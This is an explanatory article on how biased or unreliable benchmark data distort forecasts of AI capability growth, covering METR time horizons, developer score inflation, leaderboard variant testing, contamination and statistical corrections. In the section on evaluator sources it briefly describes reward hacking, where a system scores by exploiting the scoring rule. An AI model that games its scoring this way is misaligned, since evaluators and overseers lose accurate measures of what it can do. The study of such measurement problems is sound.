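# Using biased or unreliable data to forecast trends in AI capability

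## How capability trends are measured and where errors enter

A capability trend is a line that summarises how fast AI systems are improving. An analyst measures systems released at different times, plots the results against release date, fits a line through the points, and extends the line to make a forecast. Most measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

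Much of the public discussion centres on the work of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can handle, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. Task length grows a little more than threefold a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second. Both rates depend on many smaller decisions about tasks, software, scoring and human timing, and an error in any of them can end up in the forecast.

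### Fitting and extending the line

Analysts usually draw these trends on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. A quantity that doubles every seven months climbs the same distance every seven months, and its points fall on a straight line. With h for the quantity and D for the release date, the line is

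log₂ h = a + b × D

where a sets the height of the line and b its slope. Because the logarithm is to base 2, b counts doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1/b. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of the last step, extending the line. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster than the long-run rate. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

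### The time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the system has a predicted 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

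Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every try counted as a pass or a fail. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each system's results. METR writes the curve as

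success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the probability is σ(0), or one half.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, illustrate the two parameters. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the model succeeds half the time on 59-minute tasks, so h is 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. The length at which success reaches 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and since 15 is about a quarter of 59, β is about 1. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h/(h + t), which gives the model about a one in three chance on a two-hour task and one in five on a four-hour task. If β were 2, the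 curve would fall more sharply. The 80% length would rise to about 30 minutes, and the chance on a four-hour task would drop to about 6%.

Release dates are used only after these curves have been fitted. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and obtained a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. However, the final regression takes the horizons as given, so any error in estimating them carries over into the trend.

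A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, is a single capability scale estimated from many benchmarks. Because it does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, it can use far more data than the time horizon can, but its units are harder to interpret.

### Random error, offset and drift

Some errors are random. A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, but averaging over many runs reduces this kind of error. A systematic error, or bias, pushes all the measurements from one source in the same direction, so more data of the same kind will not remove it.

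A systematic error changes the slope of a trend only if the error itself changes. A constant error, or offset, moves every point up or down by the same distance, so the slope stays the same. On a logarithmic scale, a constant distance is a constant ratio, so a source that overstates every horizon by a factor of two has an offset of one doubling. Drift is an error that changes with time or with the capability of the system. If drift raises later points more than earlier ones, the line becomes steeper and the estimated doubling time is too short.

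The choice of success rate changes the length of the measured time horizons but has little effect on how fast they grow. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons became roughly five times shorter, but the doubling time was 213 days instead of 212.

METR found what looks like drift when it repeated its time-horizon measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark's human times are annotators' estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. For the easiest problems, these estimates were much shorter than the time METR's contractors needed. Weaker models depend most on easy problems, so their horizons were probably underestimated more than those of stronger models. The doubling time was around 70 days, against 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The timing method hadn't changed over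 the years, but the error varied with difficulty, and because newer systems solve harder problems, it also varied with date.

An error in the doubling time can shift a forecast much more than an error in the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues took OpenAI's model o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and asked when a successor would reach one working month, or 167 hours. That is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at their estimated rate. If the true horizons were all half as long, the date would be one doubling time, or 0.6 years, later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

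The same total drift distorts a fitted trend more when the data cover a shorter period. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months, and a source is accurate for the oldest system but reports twice the true value for the newest, with the error growing steadily in between. The error adds one doubling to the trend. Six years of data contain about ten real doublings, so the fitted doubling time is 6.4 months. Two years contain fewer than three and a half, so the fitted time falls to 5.4 months. Fits to recent data alone, which analysts use to look for acceleration, are therefore the most vulnerable to drift.

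A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The reanalysis lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the error would vary with task length, and the doubling time could change too.

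### Four kinds of source

The points on a trend line can come from an evaluator's own runs, public leaderboards, developers' published scores, or figures from inside companies.

An evaluator such as METR tests each system itself. METR first tries a model on a small development set to choose suitable software for it, then runs it six independent times on every task in a larger test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a system scores by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. Because one team applies roughly the same procedure to every model, errors are more likely to affect all the data points similarly and cancel out of the trend's slope. However, the process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR cannot cover every release.

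Public leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a benchmark, often cover many systems, but the entries may come from different teams using different set-ups. Developers also publish their own scores, usually when they launch a model. They choose the benchmarks, the set-up and the computing budget, and they have a commercial interest in the result.

Companies' internal figures describe things outsiders cannot measure, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research. These figures can be the most relevant evidence and the hardest to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

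Companies' internal figures can also differ sharply from benchmark results. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google had disclosed for their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because internal work is messier than benchmark tasks. A constant ratio between them would not affect the doubling time, but Naam argues that the ratio is growing.

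### Where errors enter

Errors first enter through the choice of tasks. Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Some of this difference seems to affect the level of performance but not the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, but that performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. Other evidence suggests that the bias changes over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models with reinforcement learning. A trend fitted to such tasks may be steeper than the trend for work in general.

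A model also needs a scaffold, meaning the software, prompts and tools it uses to attempt a task. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the set-up for o1 and for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models ran with at most minor changes. GPT-2, from 2019, could not use the scaffold, so the researchers assigned it zero on the longer tasks. They found that removing those zeros made a negligible difference. But if evaluators generally work harder to get good results from newer models, part of the measured progress comes from that extra effort rather than from the models.

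Scoring and curve-fitting choices also affect the measured trend. Scoring every run as pass or fail counts partial progress as failure, which matters most on the hardest tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the mistake had slightly steepened the trend.

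The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If so, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks they analysed, the time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement.

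The last choice is which results to publish. METR prioritises models whose results bear on risks from autonomous AI, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems. During 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a published time horizon. If a developer releases only its favourable scores, the published data will be too high on average, and if that selection becomes stronger over time, it also makes the trend look too steep.

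Anyone fitting a capability trend has to decide whether to drop a source whose bias is unknown, which loses information, or keep it, which may skew the trend. They also have to work out how a change in the measuring standard affects the trend. For example, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with its earlier set of tasks and 131 days with the revised set.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Doubling times can also differ when the tasks stay the same. METR's original tasks gave a doubling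 time of 212 days for the period since 2019 and 104 days for 2024 models alone, though the 104-day estimate was based on only a handful of systems.

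## Checking where each data point comes from

Before fitting a trend line, an analyst needs to know who ran the test behind each data point, which version of the benchmark they used, what scaffold and computing budget the model had, who decided to publish the result, and whether anyone else has measured the same system. The analyst then has to compare these facts from the oldest point to the newest. If a developer began testing its own models more generously halfway through the period, part of the apparent progress comes from the change in testing.

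### Who ran the test

A company launching a model usually publishes a table comparing it with rivals, but the company may not have measured the rivals itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that eight reports contained scores from rerunning the comparison models under a single set-up, while 22 included some or all comparison scores copied from other reports. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. An analyst who takes scores from such a table should trace each one to whoever first measured it, because two scores that seem to confirm each other may be copies of the same measurement.

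Companies also change their figures after publication. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its model Astra. The first copy put Astra's hallucination rate (how often it presents false statements as fact) at 4.2%. Three hours later the figure was 2%, and the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance. Both corrections may be right, but together they raised the measured improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. An analyst should therefore save a copy of each source and record the date.

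### Version, scaffold and budget

Two teams can report results on the same benchmark after running different tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Other differences, such as leaving out a few problems, hardly affect scores. Developers often skip problems that don't run reliably on their systems, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

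Developers rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to judge which differences apply. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. On average, the outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length, while the developers reported none.

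A well-known discrepancy from 2024 and 2025 involved all of these differences at once. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% at the time (Fortune, 2025). In Epoch AI's own test in April 2025, o3 solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

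Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing per problem, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI researcher Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for real-world use and speed, BusinessGhana reported.

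OpenAI had announced two scores for o3. Glazer, of Epoch AI, pointed out that one was at most 10% and the other at least 25%, and that no public version of the model seemed able to reach the higher one. The higher score may well have been an accurate measurement of a system that nobody outside OpenAI could use. It belongs on a chart of what developers can achieve with a very large budget, as long as the other systems had similar budgets, but it exaggerates the most recent improvement on a chart of released models.

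An independent evaluator's results can also change in meaning over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit on the tokens (word fragments) a model could read and write for each FrontierMath problem tenfold. Models had been hitting the old limit more often, and keeping it would have increasingly held back the strongest ones. But Epoch AI reran only some recent, high-performing models, so old and new scores were produced under different limits. In June 2026, it released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

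### Who decided to publish

Selective publication can inflate scores even when every run is honest. Suppose that repeated runs of one model on one benchmark scatter around the true score μ in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer runs the test n times and publishes the best result, the expected published score is

μ + σ × dₙ

where dₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It rises with n, quickly at first and then slowly.

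| Number of runs (n) | dₙ | Expected inflation if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

A developer that always publishes the best of ten runs adds about 3.1 points to every score, which is a constant offset. If the number of runs grows over time, the error becomes drift. Suppose the true score rises from 60% to 70% while the number of runs behind each published score rises from one to ten. The published score then rises from 60% to 73.1%, so progress looks 31% faster than it was. Going from ten runs to 50 would add only another 1.4 points.

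Developers can get the same effect by trying several prompts, scaffolds or versions of a model and publishing the best combination. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most of them, the published score was above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. The developers may not have intended this, since anyone who tries several prompts during development and reports the best score will inflate the result.

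There was a long dispute about selective reporting on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Its visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To see how much luck could affect ratings, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

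LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. The first point is sound, because each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. That implies a standard error of ten or eleven, so a gap of 17 points between identical models could easily arise by chance. With the same standard error, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

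Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operator objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants are assumed to differ. Luck matters less as votes accumulate. The operator also argued that if one variant really is better, helping a company find it is part of a benchmark's purpose.

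That argument holds only if the company releases the variant it tested, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of this in 2025. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still allow companies to test several variants. But a model listed on the leaderboard before its release must be identical to the released version, and its rating stays preliminary until it receives enough new votes after the release.

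Collecting new votes corrects a model's rating for luck, but not for tuning the model to the tastes of Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. If developers tune more heavily for Arena each year, Arena ratings will rise faster than general ability.

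### Whether anyone else measured the same system

The most direct way to check a developer's score is to compare it with another party's measurement, but usually there isn't one. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

Epoch AI compared published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model that it had tested itself. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

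The published score was higher than Epoch AI's result in six cases and lower in two. The largest gaps in each direction were 2.8 points above, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 2.7 points below, for Mistral Large. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The comparison was too small to rule out a modest bias. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single gap had to exceed roughly four to six points to count as significant. Across the seven scores that developers reported themselves, the average gap was 1.1 points with a standard error of about one, which is compatible with no bias or with a bias of up to three points. The comparison also included only one model per developer, so it can't show whether the gap has grown.

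It also missed a much larger gap on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark administrators often leave out the prompt and other details.

A wider comparison suggests a larger bias. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?*, a March 2026 analysis of the gap between American and Chinese models, compared 194 pairs of developer and independent scores. Developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and this difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese developers.

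The direction of this result is more believable than its size. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* explains that the project used language models to match names and settings across databases, and that its own audit found 27 methodological problems, including a bias in which model variants it compared. It also presents a pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. A few very large gaps probably account for much of the total, since the distribution has a long tail on that side.

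Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had measured the same thing. They did not report which organisation's score was higher, and their threshold does not account for random error, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, GPQA Diamond looks like an easy case, because it consists of multiple-choice questions and needs no elaborate scaffold. Set-ups can differ far more on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Reuel and colleagues also found developers' scores with no outside check most often on agentic benchmarks (15.1% of the time, against 0.8% for safety benchmarks).

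Mistakes by independent evaluators also contribute to gaps between their scores and developers' scores. Evaluators often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies. Epoch AI compared several of these hosts and found that some returned errors or cut answers short, and that the hosts served the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Early independent scores may therefore be too low for the newest models, which would make a trend look too flat.

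### Whether the answers changed over time

Even if each source has a constant error, the error in a trend line can drift if the analyst changes sources partway along it. This happens easily because developers usually publish their scores on launch day, and independent scores follow later. Suppose independent scores would show a rise from 40% to 60% over two years, but the analyst has only the developer's score for the newest model, which is five points too high. Progress then appears to be 12.5 points a year instead of 10.

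The effect of an error also depends on the scale used to fit the trend. Analysts often convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, because percentages bunch up near 100. Reporting 55% instead of 50% is an error of 0.20 on that scale, while reporting 95% instead of 90% is an error of 0.75. If a developer's scores are always five points too high, the error in log-odds therefore grows as the scores approach 100%.

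Other errors come from the benchmark itself and affect everyone who runs it. Contamination occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems come from 12 public software projects, and AI developers commonly train models on those projects' code. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

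To examine the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

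About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already close to that limit, having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Faulty tests like these flatten the trend because they lower the scores of strong models but hardly affect weak ones, which would fail the hard problems anyway.

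Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description left out. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that detail, which appears in the software's later release notes.

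Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month gain in the best score. That doesn't prove contamination caused the gain, since earlier models may also have solved some of these problems, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds. But the error is likely to grow, because the problems and their solutions stay online and newer models train on more recent data. METR's doubling time of around 70 days on this benchmark may therefore reflect contamination as well as the timing problem METR identified.

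An independent rerun would not reveal either fault, because the second evaluator would use the same problems and tests. An analyst can look for these faults by checking whether models improve equally fast on newer or private tasks that measure the same skill.

### Missing data and repeated sources

Analysts can find some faults only by examining the whole dataset. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public records but audited the records instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight) and public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa logged each release, benchmark result and correction as a separate dated event with its source, and compared successive versions of benchmarks.

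Forecasters sometimes plot capability against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of against release date. Costa found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight systems but only eight of the 27 closed ones. Time horizons existed for 26 closed systems and no open-weight ones.

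Whether a figure exists depends on who made the system and when, so the seven systems do not fairly represent the rest. Every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacked a compute estimate. A line fitted to the seven would therefore describe closed systems from earlier years, and the data could not show whether the relationship between compute and capability changed in 2026. Filling the gaps with average values would hide the problem, because it assumes that developers who disclose less resemble those who disclose more.

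Costa also counted how many of the 71 quantitative events (benchmark results and similar measurements) came from each source. There were 16 sources, but 52 of the events came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the events and adding the squares, which gave 0.542. The inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration.

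The 52 results come from one source and share tasks, human times and a fitting method, so they are not independent replications. Suppose each horizon has a random error of one doubling, plus a shared error of half a doubling. Averaging all 52 reduces the random error to 0.14 doublings, but the shared error stays at half a doubling. The results may also overlap, because Costa recorded horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which would account for all 52. Each pair would then come from the same fitted curve.

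The error that the data points share affects a trend's slope only if that error drifts over time, and an analyst can't detect drift without a second source that measured the same systems over the same period. Costa argues that the field lacks overlapping long-term programmes, which would let analysts estimate each programme's bias, and does not blame METR for the concentration of data in one source.

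The percentages depend on Costa's choices. Costa alone selected the 62 systems, partly for their relevance to the planned compute analysis, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. A sample with more leaderboard results would have been less concentrated. The shortage of second measurements is less likely to be an artefact of the selection, because Reuel and colleagues found the same shortage in a far larger collection.

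One remedy Costa recommends is repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. Compute estimates already exist for all 35 open-weight systems in the sample, so measuring time horizons for ten of them would more than double the number of systems with both figures.

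## Keeping, correcting or dropping a biased source

An analyst may have one source that is reliable but out of date, such as an independent evaluator that hasn't tested the newest systems, and another that is recent but probably too generous, such as developers' launch-day scores. The analyst can drop the generous source, use it as it stands, or correct it. The best choice depends on how large the error is and which part of the trend it affects.

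### How a source's error reaches the slope

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of measured capability, so that one unit of y is one doubling, and let t be the release date in years. Each measurement is then

y = a + b × t + δ + ε

Here a + b × t is the true trend, δ is the systematic error of the source behind that measurement, and ε is random error. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Its slope is Cov(t, y)/Var(t), where the variance Var(t) measures how widely the dates spread and the covariance Cov(t, y) measures how strongly y rises with t. Putting the expression for y into this formula gives

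fitted slope = b + Cov(t, δ)/Var(t) + Cov(t, ε)/Var(t)

The last term averages zero because the random errors are unrelated to the date, so the fitted slope is off by Cov(t, δ)/Var(t) on average.

If every point has the same bias δ, the covariance is zero and the slope b is right. The line is δ too high, so it reaches any threshold δ/b too early. Suppose capability doubles twice a year and all the data overstate it by a factor of 1.5, which is 0.585 doublings. Every forecast date is then 0.585/2 = 0.29 years, or 3.5 months, too early, no matter how far away the threshold is.

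If the same offset affects only the recent points, as after a change of source, it steepens the line because δ then rises with t. An offset in only the oldest points flattens the line.

Climate scientists have faced this problem with ocean temperature records. Ships used to measure sea temperature either in buckets of hauled-up water, which cooled by evaporation, or at the engine-room intake, where heat from the engines warmed the water. *A Dynamically Consistent ENsemble of Temperature at the Earth surface since 1850* describes both biases and stresses the need to account for how they change over time. A fleet that switched from buckets to engine intakes would record warming even if the sea's temperature stayed the same.

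*Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* found that ocean-based estimates for 1900 to 1930 were about 0.26 °C colder than land-based ones, although the two agreed closely in all other periods. Correcting the ocean readings lowers the estimated warming in the early twentieth century. It does not change estimates of warming since the mid-nineteenth century, because those compare the start and end of the record, and the faulty readings fall in between.

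### A worked example

Suppose developers release eight systems six months apart, and true capability doubles every six months. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. An independent evaluator measured the first four systems. The last four results come from a source that overstates capability by a factor of 1.5. The analyst knows which source produced each result but not how much the second source overstates capability.

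If the analyst pools the data, fitting one line as though all eight points were equally good, Cov(t, δ) is 0.2925 and Var(t) is 1.3125, so the slope is on average 0.22 doublings a year too high. The trend appears to be 2.22 doublings a year, a doubling time of 5.4 months instead of six. If a threshold is truly due three years after the last system, the pooled line reaches it about seven months early, twice the error if all eight points shared the offset.

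Growth can be estimated from the rise between systems within each source, which a constant offset does not affect, or from the jump between the average of the first four results and the average of the last four. The jump is more precise because the two averages are two years apart, but it includes the whole offset. Pooling combines both measures and gives the jump 76% of the weight.

Dropping the generous source leaves only the growth among the first four systems, which covers a year and a half. Fitting a free offset keeps all eight points and gives each source its own line. The lines have the same slope but can differ in height, so the slope is estimated from the growth within both sources and ignores the jump between them.

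Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst estimates the offset while assuming that it is probably small, by choosing a, b and d to minimise

Σ(y − a − b × t − d × s)² + λ × d²

where s is 1 for results from the generous source and 0 for the others, and d is the estimated offset. The term λ × d² penalises large offsets. With λ at zero, this is a free offset, and a very large λ forces d to zero, which is pooling. An analyst who expects offsets to scatter around zero with a standard deviation of τ should set λ to σ²/τ², where σ is the standard deviation of the random error. If τ is 0.585, λ is 0.73 and the jump gets 46% of the weight.

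The table compares the four options by the root-mean-square error of the slope, in doublings a year. This measure combines bias and random error. For example, for pooling at a factor of 1.5, it is √(0.22² + 0.15²), or 0.27.

| Treatment | No overstatement | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the source | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fit a free offset | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
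| Pool | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Partial pooling (τ = 0.585) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

If the source overstates by a factor of 1.5, even naive pooling easily beats dropping it. Pooling does worse than a free offset once the factor exceeds about 1.65, and worse than dropping the source above about 2.1. Dropping the source never beats a free offset here, because the free offset uses the same four reliable points as well as the growth within the biased source.

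Pooling works better than fitting a free offset when the true offset is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In this example that standard error is 0.72 doublings, which gives the factor of 1.65. More data shrinks the standard error, so correcting even a small offset becomes worthwhile.

Partial pooling does best at a factor of 1.5 partly because τ exactly matches the true offset, which no analyst could count on. But τ does not have to be exact. The error is 0.25 with τ half as large and 0.26 with τ twice as large, both still lower than for the other three treatments. The typical error in the threshold date is roughly 15 months after dropping the source and 8 months with partial pooling.

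The timing of the measurements can matter more than whether a biased source is kept, corrected or dropped. If the two sources had each measured every other system, instead of one taking over from the other, pooling them would have changed the slope by only 0.06. Fitting a free offset would then have given an error of 0.16, almost as low as if there had been no offset to estimate.

### Judging the size of the offset

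Statisticians have studied the same choice in other fields. In *Data enriched linear regression*, Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) started from a problem at Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers. Their method fits a regression to each dataset and penalises differences between the two regressions. They proved that for regressions with at least five coefficients and enough data, some versions of the method are more accurate on average than using the small dataset alone, however biased the large one is.

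A trend line has only two coefficients, so that guarantee does not cover it. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of estimating a single average, using only the small dataset worked best once the bias was large. Someone fitting a capability trend therefore needs some idea of how large the bias could be.

One approach is to test whether the sources disagree and pool them unless the difference is statistically significant. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) compares this procedure with several others and finds that methods that gain more accuracy when there is no bias can do much worse when the bias is large. With as few points as in the worked example, the test is nearly useless, because the estimated offset would have to exceed a factor of 2.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and a true offset of a factor of 1.5 would produce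 such a result only about 13% of the time.

*Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes an ideal rule for combining a randomised trial with observational data. Under this rule, an analyst ignores the observational data if their bias is large compared with the trial's random error, and otherwise pools the two sources as if there were no bias. Analysts can't apply the rule directly because it requires knowing the bias.

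Medical researchers often turn to expert judgement instead. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) re-examined the evidence on a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. An official British appraisal had identified 11 relevant studies but based its main conclusions on the two judged most relevant. Turner and colleagues kept eight comparative studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and adjusted each for its likely biases.

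One way to assess a biased study is to define the question you want to answer, then describe an idealised version of the study. Comparing the real study with the idealised one reveals flaws in how the researchers carried it out, and comparing the idealised study with the target question shows where even a perfect study would have measured something else. OpenAI's December 2024 score for the unreleased version of o3 may have had only the second problem.

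Assessors then gave a plausible range for each bias. If a study's result is y with sampling variance s², and the assessors expect a bias of μ with variance v, the adjusted result is y − μ with variance s² + v. A study with a more uncertain bias therefore gets less weight in the combined estimate. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from zero and almost tripled its variance.

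*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* uses a model closer to the worked example. It treats trials at low risk of bias as unbiased and adds a bias term to the others, with a mean and variance set in advance. For AI benchmarks, SPAR Research found an average gap of five points between developers' scores and independent ones, which could serve as a starting value for μ.

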